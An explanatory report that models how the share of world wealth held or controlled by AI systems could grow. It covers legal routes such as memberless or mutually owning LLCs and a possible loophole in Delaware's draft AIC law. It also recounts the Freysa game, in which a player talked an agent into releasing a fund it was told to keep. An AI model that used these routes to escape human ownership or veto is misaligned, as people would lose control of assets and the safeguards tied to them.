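# Forecasting the share of wealth held or controlled by autonomous AI systems

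## What would it mean for AI systems to hold wealth?

Autonomous AI systems are computer programs that pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. They write software, negotiate prices and spend money. People and organisations own these programs, the machines that run them and the accounts they draw on, and current law treats AI systems as property, not as owners. Economists have begun to model economies in which AI systems own assets, or in which people keep legal title to their assets but lose control of them to AI systems. Either change would increase the share of the world's wealth that AI systems hold or control, which is close to zero today.

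### Wealth, income and the capital share

Wealth is the value of what someone owns at a given moment, minus what they owe. A person with a flat worth $300,000, shares worth $40,000 and a mortgage of $220,000 has wealth of $120,000. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth, according to Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after automation.

Trammell uses "capital" to mean everything productive other than labour, such as the chair and scissors in a barber shop. Most capital is part of somebody's wealth, but some wealth is hardly capital. For example, a painting on a bedroom wall produces nothing for sale.

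Wealth is a stock and income is a flow. Suppose a barber shop has $100,000 left each year after paying its suppliers. The barbers receive $70,000 of this in wages, and the woman who owns the premises and equipment receives the other $30,000. If the premises and equipment are worth $500,000, her rate of return, r, is 6% a year. If she spends $20,000 and saves $10,000, her wealth grows by 2% that year.

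Wealth can also grow without anyone saving, when asset prices rise. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that only 20% of the growth in the world's household wealth in 2025 came from net new investment. Most of the rest came from existing assets rising in price.

The capital share is the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. In the barber shop it is 30%. Trammell gives a historical range of 20 to 40% for developed countries. WID.world's *Regional Wealth Inequality*, a chapter of the World Inequality Report 2026, reports that the global capital share rose from 39% in 1980 to 47% in 2025. The global figure is higher partly because the capital share is higher in poorer regions. The capital share doesn't show who owns the capital, so the barber shop's would still be 30% if the barbers bought the shop together.

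### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

*AI capital* is the chips, data centres, robots and software that firms use in production, whoever owns them. Today people and their companies do.

*AI-controlled wealth* consists of assets whose use an AI system decides without an effective human veto, regardless of who legally owns them. A veto is effective if a person learns of the decision in time, understands it well enough to object, and can stop it without unacceptable losses. Giving an AI system an errand does not make the money it spends AI-controlled. MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* describes a future imagined by Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab, in which a 70-year-old woman in rural India tells her AI agent that she wants to attend a festival, and the agent buys the train ticket and bargains for the hotel room. She still controls the money because she chose the trip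 and can call it off.

*AI-held wealth* is wealth legally owned by an AI system, or by an entity that AI runs and no human ultimately owns. It need not involve computing. For example, an AI system that owned only farmland would hold wealth but no AI capital.

| Asset | Who has the title | Who decides its use | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company's data centre | Shareholders | Human managers | AI capital |
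| A family's savings, invested by an AI system that the family can overrule | The family | The family, in the end | None of the three |
| The same savings, once the family can no longer overrule it in practice | The family | The AI system | AI-controlled wealth |
| A farm belonging to an entity with no human owner | The AI-run entity | The AI system | AI-held and AI-controlled wealth |

A group's wealth share is its fraction of all net assets, and s is the wealth share of AI systems. The holder of an asset may not be the one who controls it, so s can measure either the assets AI systems hold or the assets they control, and the two values can be very different.

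### Anthropic's flotation

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it offered 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81 billion, more than any earlier IPO. The shares closed that day at $97.17, giving the company a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion.

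*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a much lower value for the same closing price. The difference seems to come from the number of shares counted. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares make up 14.6% of the company, which implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares and a value of $1.3 trillion. The higher value implies about 18 billion shares, presumably including some that Anthropic has not yet issued, such as those Amazon would receive by converting its loans into stock.

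On either count, this is an enormous amount of wealth *in* AI, but none of it is AI-held. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, Lichtenberg reports, and the seven founders together own 12.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Early employees and other investors also own stakes. Amazon and Google in turn belong to their own shareholders, so the ultimate owners are households, pension funds and governments. Claude, whose work Anthropic sells, owns no part of the company. Other companies own much of the AI capital behind Claude. Anthropic rents chips from Google and Amazon, and Lichtenberg puts its minimum spending commitments at about $121 billion to Google by 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon by 2036.

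Anthropic shows how far ownership and control can separate even when everyone involved is human. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator, describes several classes of stock. Amazon and Google hold shares with a claim on profits but no vote. A company that the founders organised holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, elects most of the board through another class of stock, which also has no economic rights.

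If an AI system cast the founders' votes and chose the trustees' directors, and nobody could overrule it, the company's assets would be AI-controlled, though every shareholder's wealth on paper would be unchanged.

### Why a capital share near 100% can leave AI systems with nothing

Many forecasts about AI and the economy concern the capital share of income, and readers easily mistake them for forecasts of how much AI systems will own. Trammell expects nearly all income to go to the owners of robots once robots and computers no longer need human labour. In his account those owners are people, and he worries that there will be few of them.

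Suppose a thousand people on an island own equal shares of a robot firm that produces the island's entire output, worth $100 million a year. Nobody works, and each islander receives $100,000 a year in dividends. The capital share is 100% and s is zero. If the firm then passes to an entity with no human owner, s rises to nearly 100% and the islanders have no income that they can claim as owners. The capital share is still 100%, so tracking it alone would not reveal the change.

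AI systems could also own half of all land and shares in a country where wages still made up two thirds of income, so extensive AI ownership would not by itself show that wages had become a small part of income.

The two measures interact. If all wealth earned the same return, AI systems' share of total income would equal the capital share multiplied by s. At today's capital share of 47%, AI systems with a tenth of the world's wealth would collect 4.7% of its income, and at a capital share of 100% they would collect 10%. A rising capital share therefore increases the share of income that AI systems receive at any given s. It also shrinks the share of income paid as wages, which are what people without assets save from.

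*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) builds this distinction into an analysis of taxation. In the first stage, machines displace labour and the capital share approaches one, but people remain the main consumers of what the economy produces. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and absorb a growing part of it for purposes other than human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood present this progression as a possibility. The first stage leads to the second only if title or control passes from people to AI systems, or if AI systems accumulate assets of their own faster than people do.

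### How much wealth there is

McKinsey estimates that the world's households had a net worth of $570 trillion in 2025, up $40 trillion in a year. The wealth bands in UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* add up to about $518 trillion for 56 markets, which UBS estimates hold over 92% of the world's wealth. Scaling up for the missing countries gives at most about $563 trillion, close to McKinsey's estimate.

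With a denominator of $570 trillion, one percentage point of s is $5.7 trillion, somewhat more than the market value of Apple, the most valuable company in the S&P 500. If an AI had acquired every share of Anthropic at the close of its first day of trading, s would have risen to about 0.3%.

The household total omits several things, and some of the omissions bear directly on AI ownership.

Adding public wealth to the denominator would lower an s of 10% to between 8.6% and 9.5%, depending on the estimate of public wealth. WID.world puts private wealth at more than 500% of annual world income and public wealth, net of government debt, at 80 to 90%, so public wealth is about a seventh of the total. McKinsey's estimate implies a smaller public share, because it puts total wealth across all sectors at $600 trillion, with 95% of it in households.

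Household wealth totals include the value of companies only through the shares and other claims that households own. National accountants treat a company's equity as something it owes to its shareholders, so companies themselves have very little net wealth. But an AI-run entity with no human owner would have no shareholders to owe its equity to, and its assets would not appear in any household's accounts. AI-held wealth therefore has to be added to both the numerator and the denominator when calculating its share. AI-controlled wealth would remain in the household figures, but they would not show that an AI controlled it.

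Unlike the net figure, many headline figures also double-count wealth. Suppose a $300,000 house has a $200,000 mortgage, which a bank has funded from $200,000 of deposits. The house, the loan and the deposits are all somebody's assets and total $700,000, but the house is the only real asset among them. Counting in this way, McKinsey puts the world's gross assets at nearly $1,800 trillion, backed by $620 trillion of real assets. An AI share calculated against the gross total would look about a third of its proper size. Adding up companies' market values can also double-count wealth, because Amazon's stake in Anthropic, for example, worth about $161 billion at the offer price, is included in the value of both companies.

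UBS also excludes unfunded state pensions and human capital, the value of people's skills and future earnings. For someone with few savings, future wages may be worth more than everything they own. If machines eliminated those wages, the loss would not appear in measured wealth.

The share of wealth held by AI systems is a fraction whose numerator and denominator both depend on market prices, and prices in the AI field move quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion. By the close, that value had fallen by about $250 billion.

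### Protections that depend on wealth

A wealth-based safeguard is a protection that works only while people own or control enough wealth. The most familiar is capital income, such as dividends, rents and funded pensions, which can support people who can no longer sell their labour. Korinek and Lockwood discuss ways to spread this income, including sovereign wealth funds, which invest for a whole population, "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake in AI companies, and windfall clauses, which commit firms in advance to sharing exceptional profits. Other safeguards include shareholder votes, which let owners replace a company's directors, and political spending, which pays for campaigns, lobbying and newspapers. People's purchasing power also gives firms a reason to produce food and housing for them, and not only chips and power stations for machines. Taxes on what people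 own and spend fund courts, police and armies, and private wealth can hire lawyers and guards directly. Trammell notes that concentrated ownership of capital brings political and military power, and this would presumably also be true if the owner were not human.

Other protections do not depend on wealth. A citizen with no assets can vote, and the criminal law, at least in principle, protects her as it protects a billionaire. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over Anthropic's board does not depend on wealth either, because the trustees' stock has no financial value to them. An ordinary Anthropic share with one vote is a wealth-based safeguard, because whoever can afford more shares has more votes.

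Wealth-based safeguards do not cover everyone even now, when s is near zero. WID.world finds that the poorer half of the population owns between 1% and 5% of the wealth in every region of the world. Most of these people depend on wages, family or the state. A high human share of wealth helps them only if the people who own it, or the governments that tax those people, pass some of it on.

The remaining questions are how fast s could rise from almost nothing to a large part of the total, and at what values of s protections of this kind would stop working, since each may fail at a different point. Neither answer is much use without the other. An AI share that stayed at 5% might threaten no safeguard, but if it doubled every two years from there, it would reach 40% in six years, which is less time than many countries would need to agree on a new tax and start collecting it.

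## What can AI systems own today?

An AI system cannot legally own anything today, so the wealth AI systems legally hold is zero. But some software holds the keys to small amounts of cryptocurrency. A few lawyers have also argued since the 2010s that American company law already allows a firm that no human owns or controls.

### No AI system is a legal person

Only a legal person can own a house, sign a lease or sue a debtor. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a paper against AI personhood, distinguishes two kinds of legal person. Human beings are natural persons, with rights that belong to them by nature. Companies are juristic persons, to which the law gives some of the same powers because this makes business easier. The idea of a juristic person is traditionally credited to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote in 1250 that a monastery could have rights, though of a different kind from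 a human being's, since a monastery has no soul.

Legal personality also separates one owner's assets from another's. For this reason, the economist Claudio Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of "asset partitioning" and limited liability (abstract in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*).

An AI system is neither kind of person, so money paid to it belongs to a person or company. Several American states have also ruled out any change in advance:

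- Idaho passed the country's first such law in 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review. Section 5-346 of the Idaho Code denies personhood to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects.
- North Dakota changed its general definition of "person", in section 1-01-49 of its Century Code, to exclude AI in 2023.
- Utah followed in 2024 with House Bill 249, which also covers land, plants, weather and atmospheric gases.

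Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with a ban as of 2026. Liebman (2026), a law professor who works on animal rights, calls these laws "nonpersonhood statutes". As the lists suggest, AI was only one of the targets. The legislative history in Idaho and Utah suggests that lawmakers feared that extending personhood beyond humans would dilute human rights.

These laws deny personhood to the AI system itself. It is much less clear that they would affect a company run by an AI system, because the company is already a legal person.

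### A wallet whose keys an agent holds

Cryptocurrency lets software hold money without being a legal person. A wallet has a public address and a secret number, the private key. To spend from the address, the holder signs a transaction with the key. The network checks that the signature is valid, but not who or what produced it. An AI agent with the key can therefore receive, keep and spend money without a bank's approval.

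Whether a human can also spend the money in an AI system's crypto wallet depends on how the wallet's key is created and stored. Usually a developer creates the key and keeps a copy, or a wallet company stores the key and lets the developer set spending limits. A stricter method generates the key inside a sealed part of a processor, where even the machine's owner cannot read it. Whoever pays for the server can still switch it off, and someone may also be able to change the code.

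Having the key does not make the agent the owner. The 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code, a model for the states' commercial laws, define control of digital assets as something a *person* has. If the developer gave up every claim to the money, it would probably have no owner, and another person might be able to claim it.

Truth Terminal, the best-known "AI millionaire," shows that a wallet's label can be a poor guide to who owns it. It is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand artist and developer, connected to a social media account in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that summer. In October an anonymous person created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, the bot promoted it, and admirers sent tokens to a wallet associated with the bot. The tokens were soon worth more than $1 million.

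The bot could ask for money and influence the price of GOAT through its posts, but it could not move the tokens without Ayrey, who controlled the wallet. He described himself as a steward and planned a legal structure to hold the assets for the project. He may have been sincere, but it was up to him to keep that promise. By this report's definitions, the wealth was neither AI-held nor AI-controlled.

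Freysa, an online game launched in November 2024, gave an AI agent more power over money. Players paid to send messages to the agent, which was instructed never to release the prize fund. After 481 failed attempts, one player convinced it that its payment function was for receiving money, and it sent him the whole fund, about $47,000. No human approved the transfer. But people had written the rules and supplied the money, and the agent held the fund for only about a week.

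### Organisations run by code, and trusts

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its money in programs on a blockchain that pay out when set conditions are met, typically after a vote. The voters are people and companies that hold the organisation's tokens, so a DAO is not a machine that owns itself, despite what its name suggests. An AI agent could buy tokens and vote, and with a majority it could direct the treasury, though the other holders would still have their claims.

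Quinn (2026) notes in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that several states now recognise blockchain-governed businesses. A 2021 Wyoming law lets such a business register as a limited liability company (LLC) and allows an algorithm to manage it. Registration gives the business legal personality, so it can own assets such as a building. The business still has members, who own it as they would any other LLC.

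In a trust, a trustee has legal title to the assets and must use them for somebody's benefit or, in some cases, for a purpose. An AI system can be neither trustee nor beneficiary, because both roles require a legal person. The nearest precedent is a trust for a pet. The pet owns nothing, but the trustee must spend the money on its care, and a court can appoint someone to enforce this. A similar trust could pay for an AI system's servers.

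The Uniform Trust Code, which most states have adopted in some form, limits most non-charitable purpose trusts to 21 years and lets a court return money that the purpose does not require. Some states, including Delaware, allow such trusts to last indefinitely. If such a trust required its trustee to follow an AI system's instructions, the AI system would choose how to use the assets, and nobody would own them for their own benefit. But a human or corporate trustee would still hold legal title and would have to refuse unlawful instructions.

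### The company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a more radical method in articles published from 2014 onwards. It uses an ordinary LLC, whose owners are called members:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, under which the company must act as a particular AI system decides.
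3. She transfers money or other property to the company.
4. She resigns as a member and appoints no successor.

If the company still existed after the last step, it would own its property, the AI system would decide how to use that property, and no human would have a claim to the profits. The property would then be AI-held wealth as defined earlier, even though the AI system would still not be a legal person.

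The main objection is that LLC law generally assumes a company has at least one member. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model that many states follow, dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without one. Bayern replies that this rule is only a default. It is not on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement may not change, so an agreement could let the company continue without members. In 2018, Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on AI regulation, disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes. A judge could well conclude that legislators who let owners write their own rules did not mean to allow a company without owners.

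Bayern also describes a way around the 90-day rule. The founder forms two companies, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, as the law requires, but neither has a human member.

Even if Bayern is right about the text, practical obstacles remain. American banks generally ask a new business customer to name at least one individual who controls it. Government Technology reported in January 2026 that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, thought agentic AI probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" built into the process. Six months later, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argued in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that in several states no law clearly stops an AI agent from *operating* a company by itself, repeating a point from a 2023 *Science* essay that Nay co-wrote.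 The two statements are compatible because in Bayern's method a human starts the company and then leaves.

There seems to be no documented memberless company with significant assets, and no court ruling on whether one would be valid. The argument that it would be is plausible, but for now the law is unsettled.

### What Delaware is considering

Delaware's company law matters far beyond the state because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Quinn. In July 2025 Governor Matt Meyer signed a joint resolution that began work on a testing programme for AI (Delaware Governor's Office, 2025). Spotlight Delaware reports that Meyer replied "On it!" after the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote online in April 2026 that some state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency.

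The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), whose manager is an AI agent. The AIC could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Press coverage has described it as a company with no human in charge, which is roughly right about daily management but not about ownership.

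Every AIC must have exactly one member, either an individual or a Delaware business entity. During the test, only entities could apply. The member supplies the starting cash and must add more whenever the company's capital falls too low. In return, the member is generally not liable for the company's debts.

The member also has extensive powers:

- It can read all the company's records and change the AI agent's training.
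- It can take out profits, as long as enough capital remains.
- It can dissolve the company whenever it chooses, and it receives whatever is left after the debts.

An applicant must also swear that it can terminate the agent. If the member dies, goes bankrupt or dissolves, and nobody replaces it, the AIC must close.

An AIC's assets would therefore count as the member's wealth, as an ordinary subsidiary's assets ultimately belong to its parent. Hoel and Aguirre write that the proposal would give the AI agent "corporation-type rights in practice". That fairly describes its power to do business, but the agent would have no claim on the profits. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez explain that an AIC can sue at the agent's direction, but section 81-702 of the draft allows only the member to bring a case in the company's name, so the agent could not enforce the company's rights in court.

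The draft may not fully prevent Bayern's circle. It rules out the simplest version by forbidding one AIC from being the member of another. However, it allows an ordinary Delaware LLC to be the member and sets no condition on who owns that LLC. An AIC might therefore acquire the LLC that owns it, so that neither had a human owner. The supervising committee could refuse an application that included this plan, and the Secretary of State could close an AIC that attempted it. Both safeguards depend on officials noticing, so an explicit rule that a human must ultimately own every AIC would be safer.

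Each test could last up to 24 months, the programme would end after 30 months, and the act would expire after 36 months unless legislators renewed it. The programme's sponsors also have a stake in it. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) points out that the public case for it came from the official who would run the programme and the founder of Norm Ai, the company leading work on the framework.

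On 26 October, James Comer, who chairs the oversight committee of the US House of Representatives, asked Meyer for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn reported that, as of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature, where it would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house to pass.

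Argentina may go further. Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026) reports that President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill on AI-managed companies in late May 2026. The Senate was debating it by 24 June, according to Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026). It had not become law by late September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial* (2026) described it as granting legal personality to AI. Experts in that article called it a leap into the void with no precedent in the world.

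Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's company regulator, argues in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that the press has exaggerated the bill's significance. If the final law requires human shareholders, it will change who manages companies without allowing AI systems to own anything.

### Balances, turnover and token prices

Claims about the "agent economy" often use figures that don't measure what agents own. In an extreme example, the GOAT token had a total market value of more than $1 billion at its peak in late 2024, but human speculators owned nearly all of it. Even the small share in Truth Terminal's wallet would have sold for less than its quoted value if Ayrey had sold it all at once.

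Payments are a better sign of real activity, but they measure turnover rather than wealth. McKinsey forecast in 2025 that AI agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of the world's retail sales by 2030. Most of that would be people's own money, which agents would spend on their behalf. Quinn reports that Luna, the AI agent that manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, sets prices, orders stock and hires staff. Luna's daily decisions affect the shop's takings, but it does not own that money.

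Counts of payments can be even more misleading. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically, often a few cents at a time. At an average of ten cents, 100 million payments would total only $10 million. Some transactions are tests or attempts to make a project look busy. If a program sent the same dollar back and forth between two wallets a million times, it would generate $1 million of turnover.

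The average balance equals yearly turnover multiplied by the fraction of a year that money stays in the wallet. If agents made $10 billion a year in genuine payments and held each dollar for a week before spending it, their wallets would contain about $190 million on average, or $27 million if they held each dollar for only a day. Most of that money would still belong to the people who had funded the wallets.

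A direct count is difficult because public ledgers show balances but not whether a person or a program has the key, or whether anyone kept a copy. Project owners can label their wallets "autonomous", but they have an incentive to exaggerate.

### The starting share

It is easier to set an upper limit on the wealth AI agents control than to estimate the total. Agents that pay for things in cryptocurrency mostly need stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. About $300 billion worth of stablecoins existed at the end of 2025. If 1% of that were in wallets that AI agents controlled and no person could open or override, those agents would hold $3 billion. The true figure is almost certainly lower, since most stablecoins belong to exchanges, trading firms and ordinary users. A limit of $3 billion therefore also leaves ample room for any other cryptocurrencies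 that agents hold.

The lower limit is zero, because no AI system has legal title to anything and no memberless company has been found. A forecast based on growth rates needs a starting value above zero. A reasonable working figure is $100 million, or about two thousand funds the size of Freysa's. This figure is a judgement and could easily be ten times too high or too low.

| What is counted | Amount | Share of $570 trillion |
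|---|---|---|
| Assets that an AI system legally owns | $0 | 0% |
| Working figure, including wallets that no person can open or override | $100 million | 0.00002% |
| Upper limit | $3 billion | 0.0005% |

On the working figure, AI systems hold about one dollar in every 5.7 million. This share is so small that s would rise about a hundredfold in a day if one founder left a $10 billion company to an entity that an AI system ran and no human owned, and the courts accepted the arrangement.

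## How fast can a small share become a majority?

AI systems could come to own half of the world's wealth in less than 20 years, or not for several centuries. The time depends mainly on how much faster AI wealth grows than human wealth and how much wealth people pass to AI systems each year. There seem to be no published estimates of the date, so the times below are this report's own calculations. They are based on assumed rates and are not predictions of which rates will occur.

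### The odds formula

Suppose AI systems own $1 million in a town and the residents own $99 million, so s is 1%. If AI wealth grows by 13% in a year and the residents' wealth by 3%, AI systems end the year with $1.13 million and the residents with $101.97 million. The residents' wealth per dollar of AI wealth has fallen from $99 to about $90.

The ratio of AI wealth to human wealth is s/(1 − s), which a gambler would call the odds. At a share of 1% the odds are 1 to 99, and at 50% they are even. If no wealth passes between the two groups and both growth rates stay constant, the odds grow exponentially at the growth gap:

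odds after t years = starting odds × e^(gap × t)

The number of years AI systems would need to reach half of all wealth is the natural logarithm of (1 − s)/s, where s is their starting share, divided by the gap in annual growth rates. For a starting share of 0.01%, (1 − s)/s is 9,999 and its logarithm is about 9.2. With a gap of ten percentage points, or 0.10, AI systems would need about 92 years.

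| Starting share | Starting wealth | Gap of 3 points | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002% (today's working figure) | $100 million | 519 years | 156 years | 31 years |
| 0.01% | $57 billion | 307 years | 92 years | 18 years |
| 1% | $5.7 trillion | 153 years | 46 years | 9 years |
| 10% | $57 trillion | 73 years | 22 years | 4 years |

These rates compound continuously. With rates that compound once a year, such as 53% for AI systems and 3% for people, a share of 0.01% would take 23 years to become a majority instead of 18. The difference is much smaller when the two growth rates are close.

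Analysts of new technologies have long used the same formula. Fisher and Pry proposed in 1971 that the odds of a new product's market share form a straight line over time on a logarithmic scale (recounted in *Killer Technologies*, 2019). *Electricity in international comparison* (Kleidon, Lesch and Conser, 2025) applied the method to solar and wind power and found that their ratio to all other electricity had grown roughly exponentially for 25 years in Germany, with a similar pattern worldwide.

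If the wealth of AI systems and the wealth of people grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. UBS estimates that the world's personal wealth, measured in dollars, grew by 4.6% in 2024 and 10.8% in 2025. An AI system whose wealth grew by 12% would have grown about seven percentage points faster than people's wealth in 2024, but only about one point faster in 2025.

Even three points is a large gap to sustain by the standards of human fortunes. The richest 0.001% of people owned 3.8% of the world's wealth in 1995 and 6.1% in 2025, according to Social Capital Partners. By the odds formula, their wealth grew about 1.7 points a year faster than everyone else's, and at that rate they would need another 165 years to own half of all wealth. The gap is wider for billionaires, whose wealth has grown about 8% a year since the 1990s, according to World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic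 Inequality*, compared with 2.9% for the richest tenth of adults, who own three quarters of all wealth. A ten-point gap would be roughly twice as large as the billionaires' gap.

### What the gap consists of

An owner's wealth grows through returns and earnings from work, and shrinks through spending and taxes:

growth rate of wealth = return + (earnings from work − spending − taxes) ÷ wealth

The growth gap is this rate for AI systems minus the rate for people. In the invented example below, each figure is a yearly percentage of the group's own wealth.

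| | AI systems | People | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | +8 | +6 | +2 |
| Earnings from work | +6 | +10 | −4 |
| Spending | −1 | −11 | +10 |
| Taxes | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Growth of wealth | +12 | +2 | +10 |

AI systems are slightly better investors in this example, but most of the gap comes from spending. People have to eat, and most also want to enjoy their money. An AI system must pay for electricity and computing, but it may have no reason to spend more. Trammell likewise expects that after full automation nearly everything would go to the wealthy owners who save most and invest for the highest long-run returns.

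Earnings from work make a constant gap unlikely, because they don't rise in proportion to wealth. If an AI system with $1,000 could keep $5,000 a year from its work, its wealth would grow by 500% in the first year. The same pay would add only 0.5% to a fortune of $1 million. AI wealth could therefore grow quickly at first and then more slowly, even if AI systems kept earning and investing as well as before.

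If AI systems could keep a thousandth of the world's labour income, they would receive roughly $60 billion a year, 600 times the working figure for their present wealth.

For people, earnings from work are a defence. The less wealth people have relative to the size of the economy, the more a given amount of saved wages adds to it in percentage terms. Lieberknecht and Vermeulen (2022), in *Wealth and income inequality in the long run*, show how this can stop one group from acquiring everything. Their model divides the population into two groups, each with its own saving rate and its own share of income. In the long run a group's wealth share settles at:

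share of income × (the group's saving rate ÷ the average saving rate)

From 1913 to 2014, the richest 1% saved at an estimated rate of about 2.0 times the average in the United States and 2.2 times in France. The American estimate fits recent experience fairly well, since the top 1% received around 19% of income in the 2010s and owned nearly twice that share of wealth, about 36%.

The same reasoning applies to AI owners. Suppose they save everything and earn no wages, while people receive all the wages and save 20% of their income. Suppose also that both groups earn the same return and that capital's share of income stays at its present 47%. The AI share of wealth would then settle at about 72%, because people would keep buying assets out of their wages. If people saved 30%, it would settle at about 52%. But if wages disappeared and all income went to capital, the AI share would approach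 100% at either saving rate.

### Adding transfers from people to AI

AI wealth can also increase when people hand over assets. The transfer rate, f, is the share of human wealth that passes to AI ownership or control each year. People might leave assets to an AI-run entity, pay AI systems out of their savings, or delegate decisions until they can no longer take them back. Selling a house to an AI system at a fair price doesn't transfer wealth, since the seller gets the cash instead, but spending that cash on the AI system's services does.

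Each payment should count only once. Pay from a firm's current production counts as earnings from work and belongs in the growth gap, while payments from wealth people already have belong in f.

With both processes at work, the AI share changes at this rate:

ds/dt = gap × s(1 − s) + f(1 − s)

The first term is compounding. It is tiny when s is tiny, because AI systems have little wealth to compound, and it shrinks again when people have little share left to lose. The second term is the transfer, which is largest at the beginning, when people own nearly everything.

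Marketing researchers know this as the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to describe how new products spread. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that some customers buy a product on their own initiative and others imitate earlier buyers. Here f corresponds to the first group and the growth gap to the second. From the paper's solution to the equation, the time for AI systems to go from nothing to half of all wealth is ln(2 + gap/f) ÷ (gap + f).

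| Yearly transfer rate | First year's transfer | No gap | Gap of 3 points | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $57 billion | 6,931 years | 190 years | 69 years | 17 years |
| 0.1% | $570 billion | 693 years | 112 years | 46 years | 12 years |
| 1% | $5.7 trillion | 69 years | 40 years | 23 years | 8 years |

With a transfer rate of 1% and no gap, AI systems would own half of all wealth in about 69 years without investing better or spending less than people. A ten-point gap would shorten this to about 23 years.

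A rate of 1% would be enormous for the world as a whole, but wealth changes hands at such rates within families. In 2025, 91 heirs inherited $297.8 billion from billionaires, according to The Brew News. Billionaires' total wealth was $15.8 trillion, according to UBS figures published by Zawya, so about 1.9% of it passed to heirs that year. If an AI-run entity could inherit, some rich people could transfer large sums to it by changing their wills, even if no AI system earned any money.

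Transfers could give AI systems a substantial share of wealth even if they were worse than people at accumulating it. Suppose AI systems' wealth grew four percentage points a year more slowly than people's, because of poor investments or heavy taxes, while people transferred 1% of their own wealth to AI systems each year. The AI share would level off at 25%, where the transfers would offset the slower growth.

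### Why transfers matter most at the start

Transfers add more than compounding as long as the AI share of wealth, s, is below the transfer rate, f, divided by the gap. With a transfer rate of 1% and a ten-point gap, transfers add more until AI systems own 10% of all wealth, which takes about seven years. With a transfer rate of 0.1%, they add more until AI systems own 1%.

Today's share is far below either level. At a gap of 50 points, $100 million of AI wealth would gain about $65 million relative to human wealth in a year. A transfer rate of 0.01% would add $57 billion. If one founder left a $10 billion company to an AI-run entity, AI wealth would immediately increase by as much as a ten-point gap would add to $100 million in 46 years.

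For now, the most important decisions are whether courts accept a company with no human owner, whether an AI-run entity can inherit, and whether people keep an effective veto over the systems that manage their savings. Compounding becomes more important later, and it will also apply to any wealth that people have transferred to AI systems by then.

Studies of human fortunes give another reason to separate the two processes. Fortune (2026) reports UBS figures showing that the combined wealth of people in mainland China with $50 million to $100 million has grown by nearly 31% a year since 2000. Some of that growth presumably came from people who became rich enough to enter the group, so the figure doesn't show how fast a typical fortune grew. UBS gives a clearer example from Hungary, where the number of billionaires rose from four to eight in a year. The new arrivals could have doubled the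 group's wealth even if the existing four had gained nothing.

*Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* (Gomez, 2016) measures a related effect in the United States. It separates the average growth of fortunes already at the top from displacement, in which newer fortunes overtake older ones, and finds that displacement accounted for more than half of the rise in top wealth shares since 1983. If statisticians one day report that AI wealth grew by 60% in a year, they will need to say how much came from returns and how much from people transferring new assets to AI systems. Otherwise forecasters may mistake a burst of transfers for a lasting growth rate and project it for decades.

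### Why the curve looks harmless

Without transfers, the share follows a logistic curve, an S shape that rises very slowly at first, speeds up until the share reaches 50%, and then slows down. With a ten-point gap, the share takes 46 years to go from 0.01% to 1%, 24 more to reach 10%, and another 22 to reach 50%, so it would be below 1% for the first half of that period. Starting from today's working figure, it would stay below 1% for 110 of the 156 years needed to reach 50%.

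The yearly change in a small share is also a poor guide to later changes. At a share of 0.01%, a ten-point gap in annual growth rates adds a thousandth of a percentage point a year, which no wealth survey would detect. At 1% it adds a tenth of a point, and at 50% it adds 2.5 points. The odds double about every seven years throughout, so the rapid change near the middle doesn't require AI systems to improve.

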